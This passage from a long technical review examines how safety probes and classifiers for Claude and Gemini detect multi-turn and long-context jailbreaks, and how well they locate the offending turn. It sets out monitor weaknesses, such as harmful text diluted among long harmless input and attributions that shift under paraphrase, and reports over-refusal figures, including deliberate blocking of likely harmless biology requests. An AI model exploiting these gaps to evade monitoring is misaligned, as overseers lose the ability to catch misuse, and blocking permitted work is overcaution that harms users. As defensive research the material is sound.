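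Cunningham and colleagues also tried training on the highest score so far, which imitates live use. As with maximum pooling, training then corrects only the highest-scoring position, and they say this can make training difficult. They also tested a version that shifts gradually from the ordinary scores to the running maximum. The softmax-weighted loss with averaging outperformed both. This fits the account above, since the softmax gives every position some weight, so training can still raise the score of a harmful passage that starts with a low one.

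The weighted loss can leave the probe slow to flag harm. Suppose the harmful part covers the second and third positions, but the probe gives a high score only to the third, again with logits of −2, −2 and 3. The weighted loss is 0.08, and raising the second logit to 3 lowers it only to 0.06. With equal weights, the same change would lower the loss from 1.43 to 0.74. The weighting reduces the penalty for low scores at the start of the harm as well as in a harmless opening, because the label doesn't show where the harm begins.

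A probe might still fire early if the start of a harmful passage produces activations like those in the middle. But the loss does little to encourage this, and the activations at the end of a reply can reflect everything in it. A probe that recognized harm only once it reached the last few sentences could therefore fit the labels well, like the models in Jia and colleagues' experiments that judged only the finished solution.

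### Soft labels from a larger classifier

Cunningham and colleagues trained the probe on activations from Claude Sonnet 4. They replaced the original labels of 0 or 1 with soft labels, which are scores between 0 and 1 from a larger classifier also built from Claude Sonnet 4. Training on the original labels worked about as well.

A soft label can indicate that an exchange is borderline, but it is still one number for the whole exchange. If the two hospital exchanges had soft labels of 0.95 and 0.05, ordinary cross-entropy would still push the probe's score on their shared opening to 0.5. Developers could get finer labels by running the larger classifier on successive prefixes and using each score as the label for the point where that prefix ends. That would take more compute, and the probe would learn whatever mistakes the classifier makes about where harm begins.

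The probe stopped improving after training on about a quarter of the available exchanges. This may be because a linear probe is simple and soon learns all it can, or because further exchanges from the same synthetic source repeat the same patterns and leave the same tokens hard to tell apart.

### What the tests measured

Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to obtain harmful information. None of these people's exchanges had been used as training data. The researchers set each classifier's threshold so that it would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs, and then measured how often a harmful answer got through unflagged.

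The probe without logit averaging or loss weighting let through more harmful answers than the other versions. Adding either one helped, and using both worked best. Averaging over about 16 tokens worked better than not averaging or using a much longer window. The best probe, which reads all of Claude's layers, had an attack success rate of about 1.4%. It beat a small separate classifier and nearly matched a larger one fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5.

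The ablation is good evidence that the two remedies improve detection of harmful exchanges, but weaker evidence about localization. A grader judged the harmfulness of the entire answer, and a flag anywhere in the exchange counted as a successful defence. This included a flag on the harmless opening of a harmful exchange, or one in the last sentence, after the user had read everything useful. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that this scoring may underestimate the attack success rate.

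Because the refusal rate on WildChat is fixed, a probe that gave high scores to common harmless openings would need a higher threshold to avoid flagging too many conversations, and it would then miss more harmful answers. The gains from the two remedies are therefore indirect evidence that the remedies lower the scores of harmless text that is common in everyday chats. The gains provide little evidence about harmless text that is rare in WildChat but common in harmful exchanges.

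Scientific language may be text of this kind. At the same refusal rate on WildChat, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, as one would expect if it had learned to treat technical vocabulary as a sign of harm. Another possible explanation is that a linear probe is too simple to distinguish legitimate from dangerous chemistry, even with a correct label on every token.

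Labels on individual tokens would allow a more direct test. Annotators could mark where usable harmful content begins in a few hundred exchanges, and researchers could then count how many flags came before that point, soon after it, or too late. Researchers could also splice the same harmful passage after several different harmless openings to see whether the flag moves with the passage.

### The probe as a first filter

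In the full system, the probe is the first stage of a two-stage cascade. It screens every exchange while Claude writes, and when its score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. A false alarm by the probe then usually uses some extra computing time instead of causing a refusal, so Anthropic can set the probe's threshold low enough to catch most harmful exchanges.

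For exchanges that reach the second stage, the system combines the two logits:

final logit = 0.55 × probe logit + 0.45 × classifier logit.

If the probe gives a logit of 3 and the classifier gives −4, the result is 1.65 − 1.8 = −0.15, so the classifier overrides a fairly confident probe. If the probe gives 8, the classifier has to go below about −9.8 to bring the result under 0. The second stage may therefore not correct a probe that is confidently wrong about which text is harmful. Cunningham and colleagues keep the probe's score in the final decision because combining it with the classifier's gave better results than either alone, and because the probe's rankings of exchanges differ more from the classifiers' rankings than those rankings differ from each other.

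Anthropic ran the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, as a shadow deployment, in which a system records its decisions without acting on them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the full system would have refused 0.05% of queries. Cunningham and colleagues define the 0.05% as the share of all queries refused, although Anthropic describes it as the refusal rate on harmless queries. Some of those refusals may have been correct, so the figure is better read as an upper limit on over-refusal.

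The table compares this system with Anthropic's earlier ones. It shows how much compute each uses relative to the last-generation system, which used separate classifiers for the user's input and Claude's output.

| System | Computing cost | Queries refused |
|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade without a probe | 27.8% | 0.036% |
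| Two-stage cascade with a probe | 3.5% | 0.050% |

Anthropic reports that the new system refuses 87% fewer queries than its original classifiers, which had a published refusal rate of 0.38%. It refuses about a third fewer than the last-generation system in the table, but more than the two systems in between. These systems guarded different Claude models at different times, so small differences in refusal rates mean little. The reduction in compute is much clearer. Human testers found one serious weakness in the new system in about 198,000 attempts, the lowest rate of the four.

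### Later versions

Anthropic has kept the two-stage design and extended it to other kinds of misuse. Claude Fable 5, released earlier in 2026, used a probe followed by a classifier to block harmful cybersecurity work, as SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* reported. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, describes the same arrangement, with training data weighted towards long tasks that Claude carries out as an agent. On most interfaces, a flagged request now goes to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, so a user whose request is wrongly flagged gets a weaker answer.

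Long agentic tasks make labelling harder because an agent may read files, run programs and fix errors for hours before doing anything harmful, and one label for the whole session covers all that ordinary work. The published test results for Fable 5.1 include the share of harmful examples flagged and the share of harmless work blocked, which again don't show whether the flag came at the right step.

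They do show fewer false alarms. Fable 5.1's safeguards blocked far fewer defensive coding tasks than Fable 5's, though still more than Claude Opus 5's. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a similar change to the company's biology classifier. Staff rewrote the rules to describe harmless uses in detail, produced new training data from them and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, biology requests then triggered a switch to a weaker model about 85% less often.

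The shared-opening argument supports using better harmless examples, but the 85% doesn't measure how much they improved the placement of blame. Anthropic had deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked, and the new rules also allow more of them. Even after the update, it deliberately blocks some requests that are very likely harmless, to leave a safety margin. When a student's biology question triggers the classifier, the cause may therefore be a mistake about which words are dangerous or a boundary that Anthropic chose.

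## Google's Gemini probes: how pooling trades misses for false alarms

Unlike Anthropic's probe, Google DeepMind's probes for its Gemini language models pool a prompt's token scores into one number before training compares that number with the label. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues compared several pooling rules and found that the choice of rule largely determined whether a probe missed attacks in long prompts or flagged harmless ones. Their findings informed the probes that Google now runs on its public Gemini models.

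The probes are trained to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, using activations from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each training prompt has one label. Almost all of the 3,175 training prompts are short, and only 41 are multi-turn attacks. The test prompts can be far longer. The team made long harmless prompts, averaging more than 900,000 tokens, by attaching short coding requests to whole software repositories. They built the long attacks in a similar way, placing a harmful request at the start, at the end or just before the last repository.

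Google left long prompts out of the training data because their activations don't fit in the memory of its AI chips, and training a probe on long prompts cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. The pooling rule therefore has to work on prompts about 90 times as long as the longest attacks in the short training set.

### Four ways to pool token scores

The simplest probe gives each token a linear score, as Anthropic's does, and takes the mean.

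The other probes first pass the activations at each token j through a small neural network to get a shorter list of numbers, yⱼ. An attention probe has several heads, each with its own vectors q and v. In each head, v · yⱼ measures how harmful token j looks, and q · yⱼ determines how much the token counts. The head's score is the average of v · yⱼ over the tokens, with weights proportional to exp(q · yⱼ). The probe adds up the heads' scores.

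MultiMax, one of the team's own designs, drops the weights and takes the highest value for each head. With h heads, the score is

maxⱼ(v₁ · yⱼ) + … + maxⱼ(vₕ · yⱼ).

Each head picks its own token, so ten heads may pick ten tokens from ten different turns.

The rolling-window probe, which the team selected for further study, combines the two ideas. It computes an attention-weighted average over every run of ten consecutive tokens and takes the highest average. With aⱼ as the attention weight of token j and uⱼ as its value v · yⱼ, one head's score is

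maxₜ [(aₜ₋₉uₜ₋₉ + … + aₜuₜ) / (aₜ₋₉ + … + aₜ)].

A single odd token has less effect here than under a plain maximum, unless the attention weights favour it strongly.

### One harmful passage among a thousand

As an invented example, suppose a harmful passage scores 8, a harmless one scores −2, and the system raises an alarm above 0. Suppose also that attention gives the harmful passage about 20 times the weight of a harmless one because their q · y values differ by 3.

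| Input | Mean | Attention | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 harmful passage, 2 harmless | 1.3 | 7.1 | 8 |
| 1 harmful passage, 1,000 harmless | −1.99 | −1.8 | 8 |
| 1,000 harmless passages | −2 | −2 | −2 |

The mean catches the attack in the short input but not in the long one. Lowering the threshold wouldn't help, because the long input scores only 0.01 more than harmless text, and the scores of real harmless prompts vary by more than that.

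Attention delays the problem until inputs get longer. In the short input, the harmful passage already gets 91% of the weight, so training on such inputs does little to raise that share. Among 1,000 harmless passages, the same difference of 3 in q · y gives it only 2%. It would need a difference of about 6.9 to get half the weight.

The harmless text doesn't affect the maximum in this example, but only because every harmless passage scores exactly −2. If one harmless passage in 1,000 scored above 0 by chance, independently of the others, an input of three harmless passages would set off a false alarm 0.3% of the time, and an input of 1,000 would do so 63% of the time. Keeping false alarms on the longer input to 1% would require that only about one harmless passage in 100,000 score above 0.

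### Results on long prompts

The experiment produced both kinds of failure.

| Probe | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts too | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Maximum per head | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Maximum per head, 20 heads | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Rolling windows (selected) | 3.0% | 1.2% |

Kramár and colleagues write that attention probes suffer from "overtriggering" on long inputs, but theirs flagged no long harmless prompts and missed most of the attacks, which dilution explains better. The third row shows that attention probes can handle long inputs if they are trained on them, though this takes 22 times as much compute. On public datasets where the training and test texts were alike, attention probes did at least as well as the designs based on maxima.

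The 20-head probe raises false alarms partly because it adds up the heads' maxima. If each head's maximum is 0.5 higher on a long harmless prompt than on a short one, the total is 5 higher with 10 heads and 10 higher with 20. A threshold that suits short prompts is then too low for long ones.

The team set every threshold on short prompts, counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a miss. They also report results for a ratio of fifty to one, which favours higher thresholds. At fifty to one, the 20-head probe flagged 23.4% of long harmless prompts instead of 82.1%, and still missed only 0.9% of long attacks. However, the share of short jailbreak prompts it missed rose from 7.6% to 57.4%. A threshold that rises with input length might avoid some of this trade-off. The comparison between the two ratios isn't exact, because the team trained each probe 100 times and kept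 the run that did best under the chosen ratio, so the results may come from different runs.

An automated search also produced a probe that uses maxima. The team gave an attention probe as the starting point to AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs and keeps the best ones. After about 2,500 attempts, its best design took both the highest and the lowest values across the prompt. That probe missed 4.8% of long attacks and flagged 1.7% of long harmless prompts. The search used some long prompts to choose between designs, so it drew on information about long inputs that a developer with only short data would lack.

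Dilution also affects language models used as safety classifiers. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) hid short unsafe passages in Wikipedia text and tested 15 such classifiers, counting strict and loose settings separately. As the input grew from about 250 to 32,000 words, the average share of unsafe inputs caught fell from 76% to 25%. When they filled the space with copies of the unsafe passage instead, the share fell only from 85% to 68%, so most of the loss came from the harmless text rather than from length itself.

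Chen and colleagues improved the results by splitting inputs into chunks, so that the unsafe passage made up more of the text the classifier read at once. But flagging an input whenever any chunk looks unsafe is equivalent to taking the maximum of the chunk scores, so it carries the same risk of false alarms on long inputs.

### Training with one rule and using another

A developer can train a probe with one pooling rule and use it with another. For example, the team trained a probe on the mean but used it with the maximum of a moving average that weights each token's score and the previous average equally.

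They tested such combinations on multi-turn conversations generated for the test. The attacks begin with harmless or ambiguous questions about cybersecurity and become openly malicious over several turns. The hard negatives develop in a similar way but never become malicious.

| Trained with | Used with | Attacks missed | Hard negatives flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Mean | 63.3% | 8.2% |
| Mean | Maximum of moving average | 5.4% | 75.4% |
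| Attention | Attention | 35.9% | 3.3% |
| Attention | Maximum per head | 2.7% | 70.5% |
| Maximum per head | Maximum per head | 30.5% | 3.3% |
| Rolling windows | Rolling windows | 26.3% | 11.5% |
| Rolling windows | Maximum per head | 22.0% | 11.5% |

The probe that was trained with an average and switched to a maximum afterward caught nearly every attack, but it also flagged most of the harmless conversations. The probe that used a maximum both during and after training flagged only 3.3% of the harmless conversations, so the maximum alone doesn't explain the false alarms.

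For example, suppose a harmless question about a past security breach has 100 tokens. Five consecutive tokens, which name the exploit, score 6, and the other 95 score −3. The mean is −2.55, which corresponds to a probability of harm of 0.07. This error is small, and training on the mean spreads the correction over all 100 tokens, so each of the five gets a downward push of about 0.0007. Training on the maximum would give the highest token a push of almost 1. After training on the mean, the five tokens therefore still score close to 6. The moving average climbs to about 5.7 by the fifth of them, and the system raises a false alarm.

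Changing the pooling rule does little harm when the two rules are similar. The rolling-window probe already takes a maximum over short stretches, so training has corrected most brief spikes. But with 20 heads, the same change raised the share of hard negatives flagged from 6.6% to 24.6%.

A higher threshold can prevent some of the false alarms. With the ratio of fifty to one, the attention-trained probe used with a maximum flagged 24.6% of hard negatives and missed 16.2% of attacks. The mean-trained probe still flagged 67.2% of them, which suggests that many harmless conversations contain short stretches that it scores as highly as real attacks.

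*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) reports a similar loss in other language models. Its probes were trained on the activations at the last token of each text. Scoring each text by the maximum over all tokens instead lowered AUC in all six cases, by up to 0.10. The researchers did not fit probes to every token, so the result shows the drop caused by training and scoring on different tokens, but leaves open whether a probe trained for the maximum would do as well.

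Even the better probes missed many multi-turn attacks, and dilution is probably not the main reason. The attention probe trained on long prompts missed only 1.3% of long attacks but 29.3% of multi-turn ones. The 41 multi-turn attacks in the training data may have been too few, or the probes may be worse at detecting a malicious purpose that emerges gradually. Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted as a classifier, missed only 13.5% of the multi-turn attacks but flagged 19.7% of the hard negatives.

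The multi-turn figures are also imprecise. They are based on 259 attacks and 61 hard negatives, so the selected probe's 11.5% is seven of the hard negatives, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 22%. The difference between 11.5% and 75.4%, or 46 conversations, is too large to be chance, but the difference between 3.3% and 11.5% is only five conversations. Kramár and colleagues stress their wide error bars and could not establish which of their top designs was best. The conversations are also synthetic, and real users may change the subject or reveal their purpose differently.

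### Which passage set off the alarm?

The team had no labels for individual tokens. They knew where they had inserted the harmful requests in the long attacks, but they report only whether a probe flagged the prompt, not whether its highest-scoring window fell inside the request.

The selected probe flagged 97% of long attacks and 1.2% of long harmless prompts, which suggests that the inserted request caused most of its alarms. But the team chose repositories related to each request, so the attack prompts may also contain more code that resembles hacking tools. Scoring each attack prompt again without the request would help show whether the request or the code caused the alarms. The 20-head maximum probe flagged all of the attacks and 82.1% of the harmless prompts, so its alarms are very weak evidence that a prompt contains a harmful request.

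The experiments also leave the timing of alarms untested, since the probes judged complete inputs. An attention probe can update its score cheaply as each token arrives:

new average = old average + β × (new value − old average),

where β is the new token's share of all the attention weight so far. If all tokens had equal weight, a harmful reply of 50 tokens would make up 5% of the average after 950 earlier tokens, but only 0.05% after 99,950. The probe would therefore react less and less to each new turn. A running maximum reacts as strongly late in the conversation as at the beginning.

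Another way to avoid dilution is to read only the last token, whose activations can reflect everything before it. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026), this gave an average AUC of 0.952, compared with 0.885 for the maximum over all tokens and 0.853 for the mean. The texts had at most 512 tokens, so the result may not hold for long prompts. A turn-level monitor could do this after every message, but like any score for the conversation so far, the result wouldn't identify which message was responsible.

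### Between the maximum and the mean

He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, argue that a probe trained on its maximum score learns to react to a few alarming words. They instead average the eight highest-scoring windows of 16 tokens. In training, a harmful exchange must then have several high-scoring windows, and a harmless one must have a low average even over its eight highest-scoring windows. They also penalize scores that vary sharply within a harmless exchange.

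They compared this rule with Google's rolling-window probe and Anthropic's softmax-weighted loss on three open models, using one label per exchange. Their measure summarizes detection at false-alarm rates between 0.1% and 10%, with 100 as a perfect score. On biology data with Llama 3.1, Google's design scored 56.5, Anthropic's 65.4 and the average of eight windows 78.8. On chemistry data, the scores were 70.1, 78.9 and 81.0.

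Google's low biology score comes almost entirely from one of the two test sets. The rolling-window probe scored 93.4 at separating attacks from everyday chats, but only 19.6 on a set where both the harmful and harmless conversations are about biology. The full method of He and colleagues scored 68.3 on that set. These results support their explanation, since a probe that reacts to technical words can do well against everyday chats and still fail when the harmless conversations are technical too. But their test exchanges averaged about 3,000 tokens, so the tests don't show how an average of eight windows would handle a prompt of 900,000 tokens.

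Eight windows worked better than four or 16. With 16, weaker windows dilute the evidence again, He and colleagues suggest. But the windows overlap, so the top eight can be neighbours that together cover only 23 tokens. One sentence full of technical terms could therefore trigger an alarm, although the rule is meant to require support from several parts of the exchange. The probe cleared a conversation that Anthropic's design had flagged, in which a novelist wanted a name for a fictional disease and suggested "Neo-Ebola". It still flagged players asking how to spread a virus in the game *Plague Inc.*, where the suspicious language runs through the whole conversation.

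## MTAG-Bench: checking which turns carried the harm

Anthropic's and Google's tests didn't measure whether a probe reacted to the right part of a conversation. Subramanian and colleagues built a dataset, MTAG-Bench, for checking this in unsafe chatbot conversations. Its labels use the removal sense of "offending turn", so a turn counts if the conversation would have gone more safely without it.

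### How a turn gets its label

The procedure starts with a conversation in which a judge, itself a language model, has rated an assistant reply as unsafe. The researchers select a few user turns near the first such reply, along with earlier turns that may have contributed. They replace one of these with a neutral message, such as "Can you summarize the main points we have discussed so far?" The assistant then answers again, with the user's other turns unchanged, and the judge scores the new conversation between 0 and 1. The effect of the turn is

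Δ = unsafe score of the original − unsafe score after the replacement.

A turn with Δ of at least 0.40 gets a strong label as evidence of harm. A turn with Δ between 0.25 and 0.40 gets a weak one, which counts 0.7 times as much in training. Negative-control text must change the score by less than 0.15 in either direction.

Suppose the hospital conversation has an unsafe score of 0.9, and replacing message 3, the request for the payroll email, lowers it to 0.1. Message 3 then gets a strong label, with a Δ of 0.8. Message 7, the confession, should get no label, because the user already has the email by then. But the judge scores the whole conversation, and without the confession the user just looks like a trainer preparing an exercise. If the judge lowers its score for that reason, message 7 gets a label for revealing the harm.

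To rule out random variation, the researchers make the assistant's replies deterministic and discard any test in which the unedited conversation doesn't reproduce the stored one. The change in score must then come from the replacement, but this doesn't show that the replaced text was harmful, since almost any edit might change a borderline reply. In a separate experiment, deleting a random 15% of the user's words turned 43% to 50% of unsafe final replies into safe ones, depending on the judge.

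### The conversations and the model

MTAG-Bench contains 4,167 conversations. The main set has 1,217 unsafe and 1,217 harmless ones, averaging 17.6 turns, half of them by the user. Another 1,146 are used only to train the conversation-level verdict, and 587 are hard negatives reserved for testing. In part of the data, a language model plays the attacker and adapts each message to the assistant's last reply. In the rest, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 wrote all the user's messages in advance. The assistants are much smaller models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 32B.

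Each unsafe conversation in the main set has a harmless version with the same scenario but a safe goal, much like the hospital exchange that ends in a slide deck instead of a fraudulent email. The harmless versions serve as hard negatives in training.

The trained model, MTAG-Probe, is a text classifier with its own encoder, so unlike the probes in the last two sections it doesn't read the assistant's activations. It encodes each turn separately and then compares the turns with one another. It has three outputs: the probability that the conversation is unsafe, a score for each user turn, and a score for each token in the user's turns. Each output has its own final layers, known as a head, and its own loss:

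L = L(conversation) + α × [L(turns) + L(tokens)].

α is 0 for the first five passes through the data, so the model learns only to classify conversations. The other two losses then phase in. The turn head learns from labels on single turns, including 1,081 turns marked as evidence in 582 training conversations, so its training is ordinary supervised learning rather than MIL. No pooling rule connects the turn scores to the verdict.

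MTAG-Probe scores each turn using the whole conversation, including later turns. This helps an auditor find the harmful turn afterwards, but the scores don't show what a monitor could have detected when that turn arrived.

### Ranking turns and knowing when to blame none

Subramanian and colleagues compared MTAG-Probe with two language models asked to name the offending turns: the judge from the labelling procedure and the assistant that gave the unsafe answer. They used 250 test conversations, 100 of which have a labelled turn. All results are percentages.

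| Measure | MTAG-Probe | LLM judge | Answering model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn F1 | 63.6 | 39.5 | 35.6 |
| Precision | 56.2 | 30.8 | 25.8 |
| Recall | 73.3 | 55.2 | 57.1 |
| Top-ranked turn is correct | 85.0 | 83.0 | 59.0 |
| False attribution | 28.7 | 94.7 | 99.3 |

The judge ranked a correct turn first almost as often as MTAG-Probe did. Its F1 is much lower mainly because it named a turn in 142 of the 150 conversations that have no labelled turn. A moderator who already knows that a conversation is unsafe could use the judge to decide which message to read first, but if the judge were run on every conversation, it would flag a turn in almost all of them.

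These judges are Mistral models with 7 and 24 billion parameters, small by current standards, so the results don't show how well the strongest models would do. The comparison also omits conversations in which the judge (27% of cases) or the answering model (15%) failed to answer in the required format.

MTAG-Probe's F1 of 91.5 for finding the right words is less informative than its turn score, though it looks better. In a related comparison, 82.4% of the scorable characters were positive, so marking every one as positive would give an F1 of about 90.

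The false-attribution figures in the table also need care, because not all of the 150 conversations are harmless. The larger test set has 354 conversations, of which 237 have no labelled turn but only 182 are harmless. The researchers must therefore have classed at least 55 of the 237 as unsafe without finding a turn that passed the replacement test. If MTAG-Probe names the right turn in one of these, the measure still counts it as a false attribution.

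The 587 hard negatives, which contain safety-related language but no harmful goal, give a cleaner measure of wrongly marked turns. MTAG-Probe marked at least one turn in 42.2% of them, compared with 81.6% for the judge and 93.9% for the answering model. MTAG-Probe's errors were concentrated, with about three in each affected conversation. It marked 19.8% of all their user turns, which would have affected about 75% of the conversations if the errors had been independent.

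A developer could avoid many of these errors by showing the flagged turns only when the conversation-level verdict is also unsafe. MTAG-Probe classified 20.4% of the hard negatives as unsafe, so the false attribution rate could then be no higher than that. The drawback is that flagged turns would also be hidden in the 21.4% of unsafe test conversations that the verdict misses. In at least 128 hard negatives, the model flagged a turn in a conversation that it classified as safe. This can happen because turns and conversations have separate heads. It couldn't happen under maximum pooling with one threshold for both.

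Subramanian and colleagues also paraphrased each user turn while keeping the assistant's replies and the original labels. On the larger test set, turn F1 fell from 61.9 to 46.9, while false attribution hardly changed. Turn ranks before and after paraphrasing had a correlation of only 0.419. Some labels may have become wrong, since an assistant might respond differently to the new wording and the researchers did not repeat the replacement tests. But the 15-point drop suggests that the turn scores depend heavily on phrasing, which an attacker can easily change.

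### A comparison with human readers

Two annotators read all 182 unsafe test conversations without seeing the labels or the model's output. They marked the user turns they considered essential to the unsafe outcome, and only then saw the 15% of user words that MTAG-Probe had scored highest. Both annotators judged 117 of the conversations at least partly unsafe. In 116 of these (99.1%), the highest-scored words overlapped with at least one turn marked by each annotator, though not necessarily the same turn. When the annotators agreed on a turn, MTAG-Probe found it in 121 of 126 cases.

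The highlights can cover several turns, which makes a hit more likely. On average, about a quarter of the highlighted turns were ones neither annotator considered essential. Choosing the same number of turns at random gave a hit in 34.8% of conversations. The check also covers only conversations that people had judged unsafe, so it doesn't test whether the model avoids highlighting turns in harmless ones.

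Leave-one-turn-out is the most relevant baseline for a developer without turn labels. It masks one user turn at a time and ranks the turns by how much masking each one lowers the probability that the conversation is unsafe. It had a hit in 83 of the 117 conversations, or 70.9%. In all 33 conversations where only one of the two methods had a hit, that method was MTAG-Probe.

However, the baseline gets its probabilities from MTAG-Probe's conversation classifier, which shares most of its layers with the turn and token heads, so its training also used turn and token labels. The 70.9% therefore isn't what a developer would get from conversation-level labels alone. Measuring that would require applying leave-one-turn-out to a classifier trained only on conversation-level labels, and Subramanian and colleagues report no such test.

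Leave-one-turn-out may also have trouble because it masks only the user's message. If it hides message 3 of the hospital conversation, the classifier can still read the fraudulent email in message 4. The labelling procedure avoids this by having the assistant answer again.

Subramanian and colleagues also used such a replay to test MTAG-Probe. They deleted the 15% of user words that it ranked highest and regenerated the assistant's later replies. This made 84.3% of unsafe final replies safe, while random deletion made 49.5% safe under the same judge, so the highest-ranked words influenced the assistant as well as the monitor. But when they regenerated the replies without deleting any words, this judge rated only 99 of the 182 final replies unsafe, and a different judge only 51. The 84.3% applies only to conversations in which the harm recurred.

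### Detecting harm without locating it

Subramanian and colleagues trained versions of MTAG-Probe with some parts removed to see which parts matter. The table gives detection as average precision, which is 100 when a model ranks every unsafe conversation above every harmless one. The last column shows how often a version's verdict changed from unsafe to safe after the researchers deleted the 15% of user words that version ranked highest, leaving the assistant's replies unchanged.

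| Version | Detection | Turn F1 | Verdicts changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 94.5 | 61.9 | 48.4% |
| No comparison between turns | 97.5 | 50.6 | 17.0% |
| Trained on conversation labels only | 96.3 | 6.8 | 4.9% |

The version in the last row has a turn head, but nothing in its training corrected that head. Its turn scores come from layers that remain close to their random starting values, so an F1 of 6.8 is unsurprising and doesn't prove that conversation-level labels can't teach localization. Subramanian and colleagues conclude only that training for detection is not sufficient for attribution.

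A fair test of MIL would make the verdict depend on the turn scores, for example through conjunctive pooling, so that conversation labels could correct them. This version combines the turns through learned attention weights, so researchers could also test it unchanged by comparing those weights with the turn labels and with the leave-one-turn-out ranking.

The middle row is better evidence that detecting and locating harm are different skills. This version did learn from turn labels, but it scores each turn without comparing it with the others. Turn F1 fell by 11 points, while detection rose by 3. This is probably because an unsafe conversation contains an unsafe reply, which is often recognizable by itself, but working out which user message led to that reply requires context. Each version was trained only once, so the gain in detection could be chance, but even if detection were unchanged,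 a developer couldn't judge localization from the conversation-level score.

Measures of localization can also disagree with each other. Subramanian and colleagues compared six candidate designs on separate development data. The candidate that ranked the labelled turns best also had the highest detection score, but its verdicts hardly depended on those turns: deleting its top-ranked words changed only 9.9% of its unsafe verdicts. The researchers chose a design with slightly worse rankings, for which the same deletion changed 41.2% of unsafe verdicts.

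### How reliable are the labels?

The annotators' judgments also cast doubt on some of the labels. Both annotators confirmed the unsafe outcome in 84.2% of the conversations with strong evidence from replacing a passage. They confirmed it in only 41.9% of the conversations where a language model had found the outcome unsafe but no passage passed that test. This second group makes up 86 of the 182 unsafe test conversations, so the detection scores partly measure agreement with doubtful labels.

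The turn labels are more reliable, because a turn gets a label only if replacing it lowers the score. According to the combined published counts, both annotators confirmed the unsafe outcome in 93 of the 117 test conversations with a labelled turn. In another 15, about one in eight, neither annotator saw an unsafe outcome, even though the conversation has a labelled "offending turn".

The replacement test also misses some harm. Of the 117 conversations that both annotators judged unsafe (a different group that happens to be the same size), 24 have no labelled turn. The annotators agreed on at least one essential turn in all but nine of the 117, so at least 15 of those 24 contain a turn that both independently picked as essential.

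Some of these turns may not have been among the candidates, and some tests may have been invalid. In other cases, the harm may have depended on several turns. Suppose a conversation has an unsafe score of 0.9, and replacing any one of four turns lowers it by 0.2. Each drop is below the threshold of 0.25, although replacing all four turns might make the conversation completely safe. Replacing turns in pairs would catch more of these cases, but a conversation with nine user turns has 36 pairs, and each requires another replay.

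The labels cover only user turns, so MTAG-Probe can't point to message 4 of the hospital conversation, where the assistant writes the email, even though that is the offending turn in the enabling sense. It also can't attribute harm to a document or tool output that misleads an AI agent. Subramanian and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest extending attribution to everything an agent reads and does.

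All of the main data is synthetic, and MTAG-Probe seems to transfer poorly to attacks written by people. Its verdict caught 16.8% of 537 conversations from a collection of human jailbreaks, while Llama Guard, a ready-made safety classifier, caught 35.2%. This test left out the assistant's final reply, which may have been the clearest sign of harm.

### Signals that become clearer too late

Many monitors score every turn and blame the one with the highest score. Husieva and Alvarez (2026), in *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, offer a reason to expect that turn to come late. They examined the activations of three open language models during automated attacks of up to ten turns. At a given layer, they computed a direction

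v = average activation for harmful goals − average activation for harmless goals.

The further a turn's activations lie along v, the more the turn resembles those in harmful conversations. The resulting scores separated harmful from harmless conversations only weakly in early turns, but much better in middle and late ones. They were generally more accurate when the model could read the whole conversation so far.

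Husieva and Alvarez use label copying, treating every turn as harmful if the attacker's goal is harmful, so a weak signal in the early turns isn't necessarily a failure. A monitor shouldn't be able to distinguish message 1 of the hospital conversation from the same message sent by a real trainer. The trend is still a problem for localization, because a score that rises as the attacker becomes more explicit may peak at message 7, after the harm is done.

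The rise may partly reflect differences in topic. Husieva and Alvarez derived v from harmful and harmless goals matched by topic, but their test goals are not matched. The harmful ones include building an atomic bomb and the harmless ones include roasting a turkey, and this difference in subject probably becomes more obvious as a conversation continues. Husieva and Alvarez also stress that their results are correlations, since they didn't alter the activations to see whether the attacks would then fail.

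Subramanian and colleagues used these conversations to test whether the words MTAG-Probe highlights also affect other monitors' verdicts. They took the 926 that Llama Guard classified as unsafe and deleted the 15% of user words that MTAG-Probe ranked highest. Llama Guard then classified 50.6% of them as safe, compared with 17.7% after random deletion. For ShieldGemma, another safety classifier, the figures were 28.7% and 15.2%. The highlighted words therefore affect these classifiers' verdicts as well as MTAG-Probe's. But Llama Guard had flagged only 11.5% of the harmful conversations, so the test covers a small and probably more obvious part of them.

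### The decisive step in failed agent logs

Researchers who study AI agents face a similar localization problem when they try to find which step caused a task to fail. Their most widely used benchmark, Who&When, consists of 184 logs of failed tasks that several agents worked on together. Each log has a label for the earliest step where an error played a decisive role in the failure.

Progress on this benchmark has been slow. In September 2025, *RAFFLES* (2025) reported using Claude Sonnet 4 to propose and check candidate steps, finding the exact step in 51.6% of the shorter logs and 27.6% of the longer ones, or 44.0% overall. Luo, Ling and Fang (*CoLFA*, 2026) reran that system with the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 and again got 44.0%. Their own method, which gives the model a shortened log organized around how agents passed work to one another, reached 46.2% with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 46.7% with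 GLM-5.3-Flash. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 28.3% when it was simply given the whole log and asked for the step.

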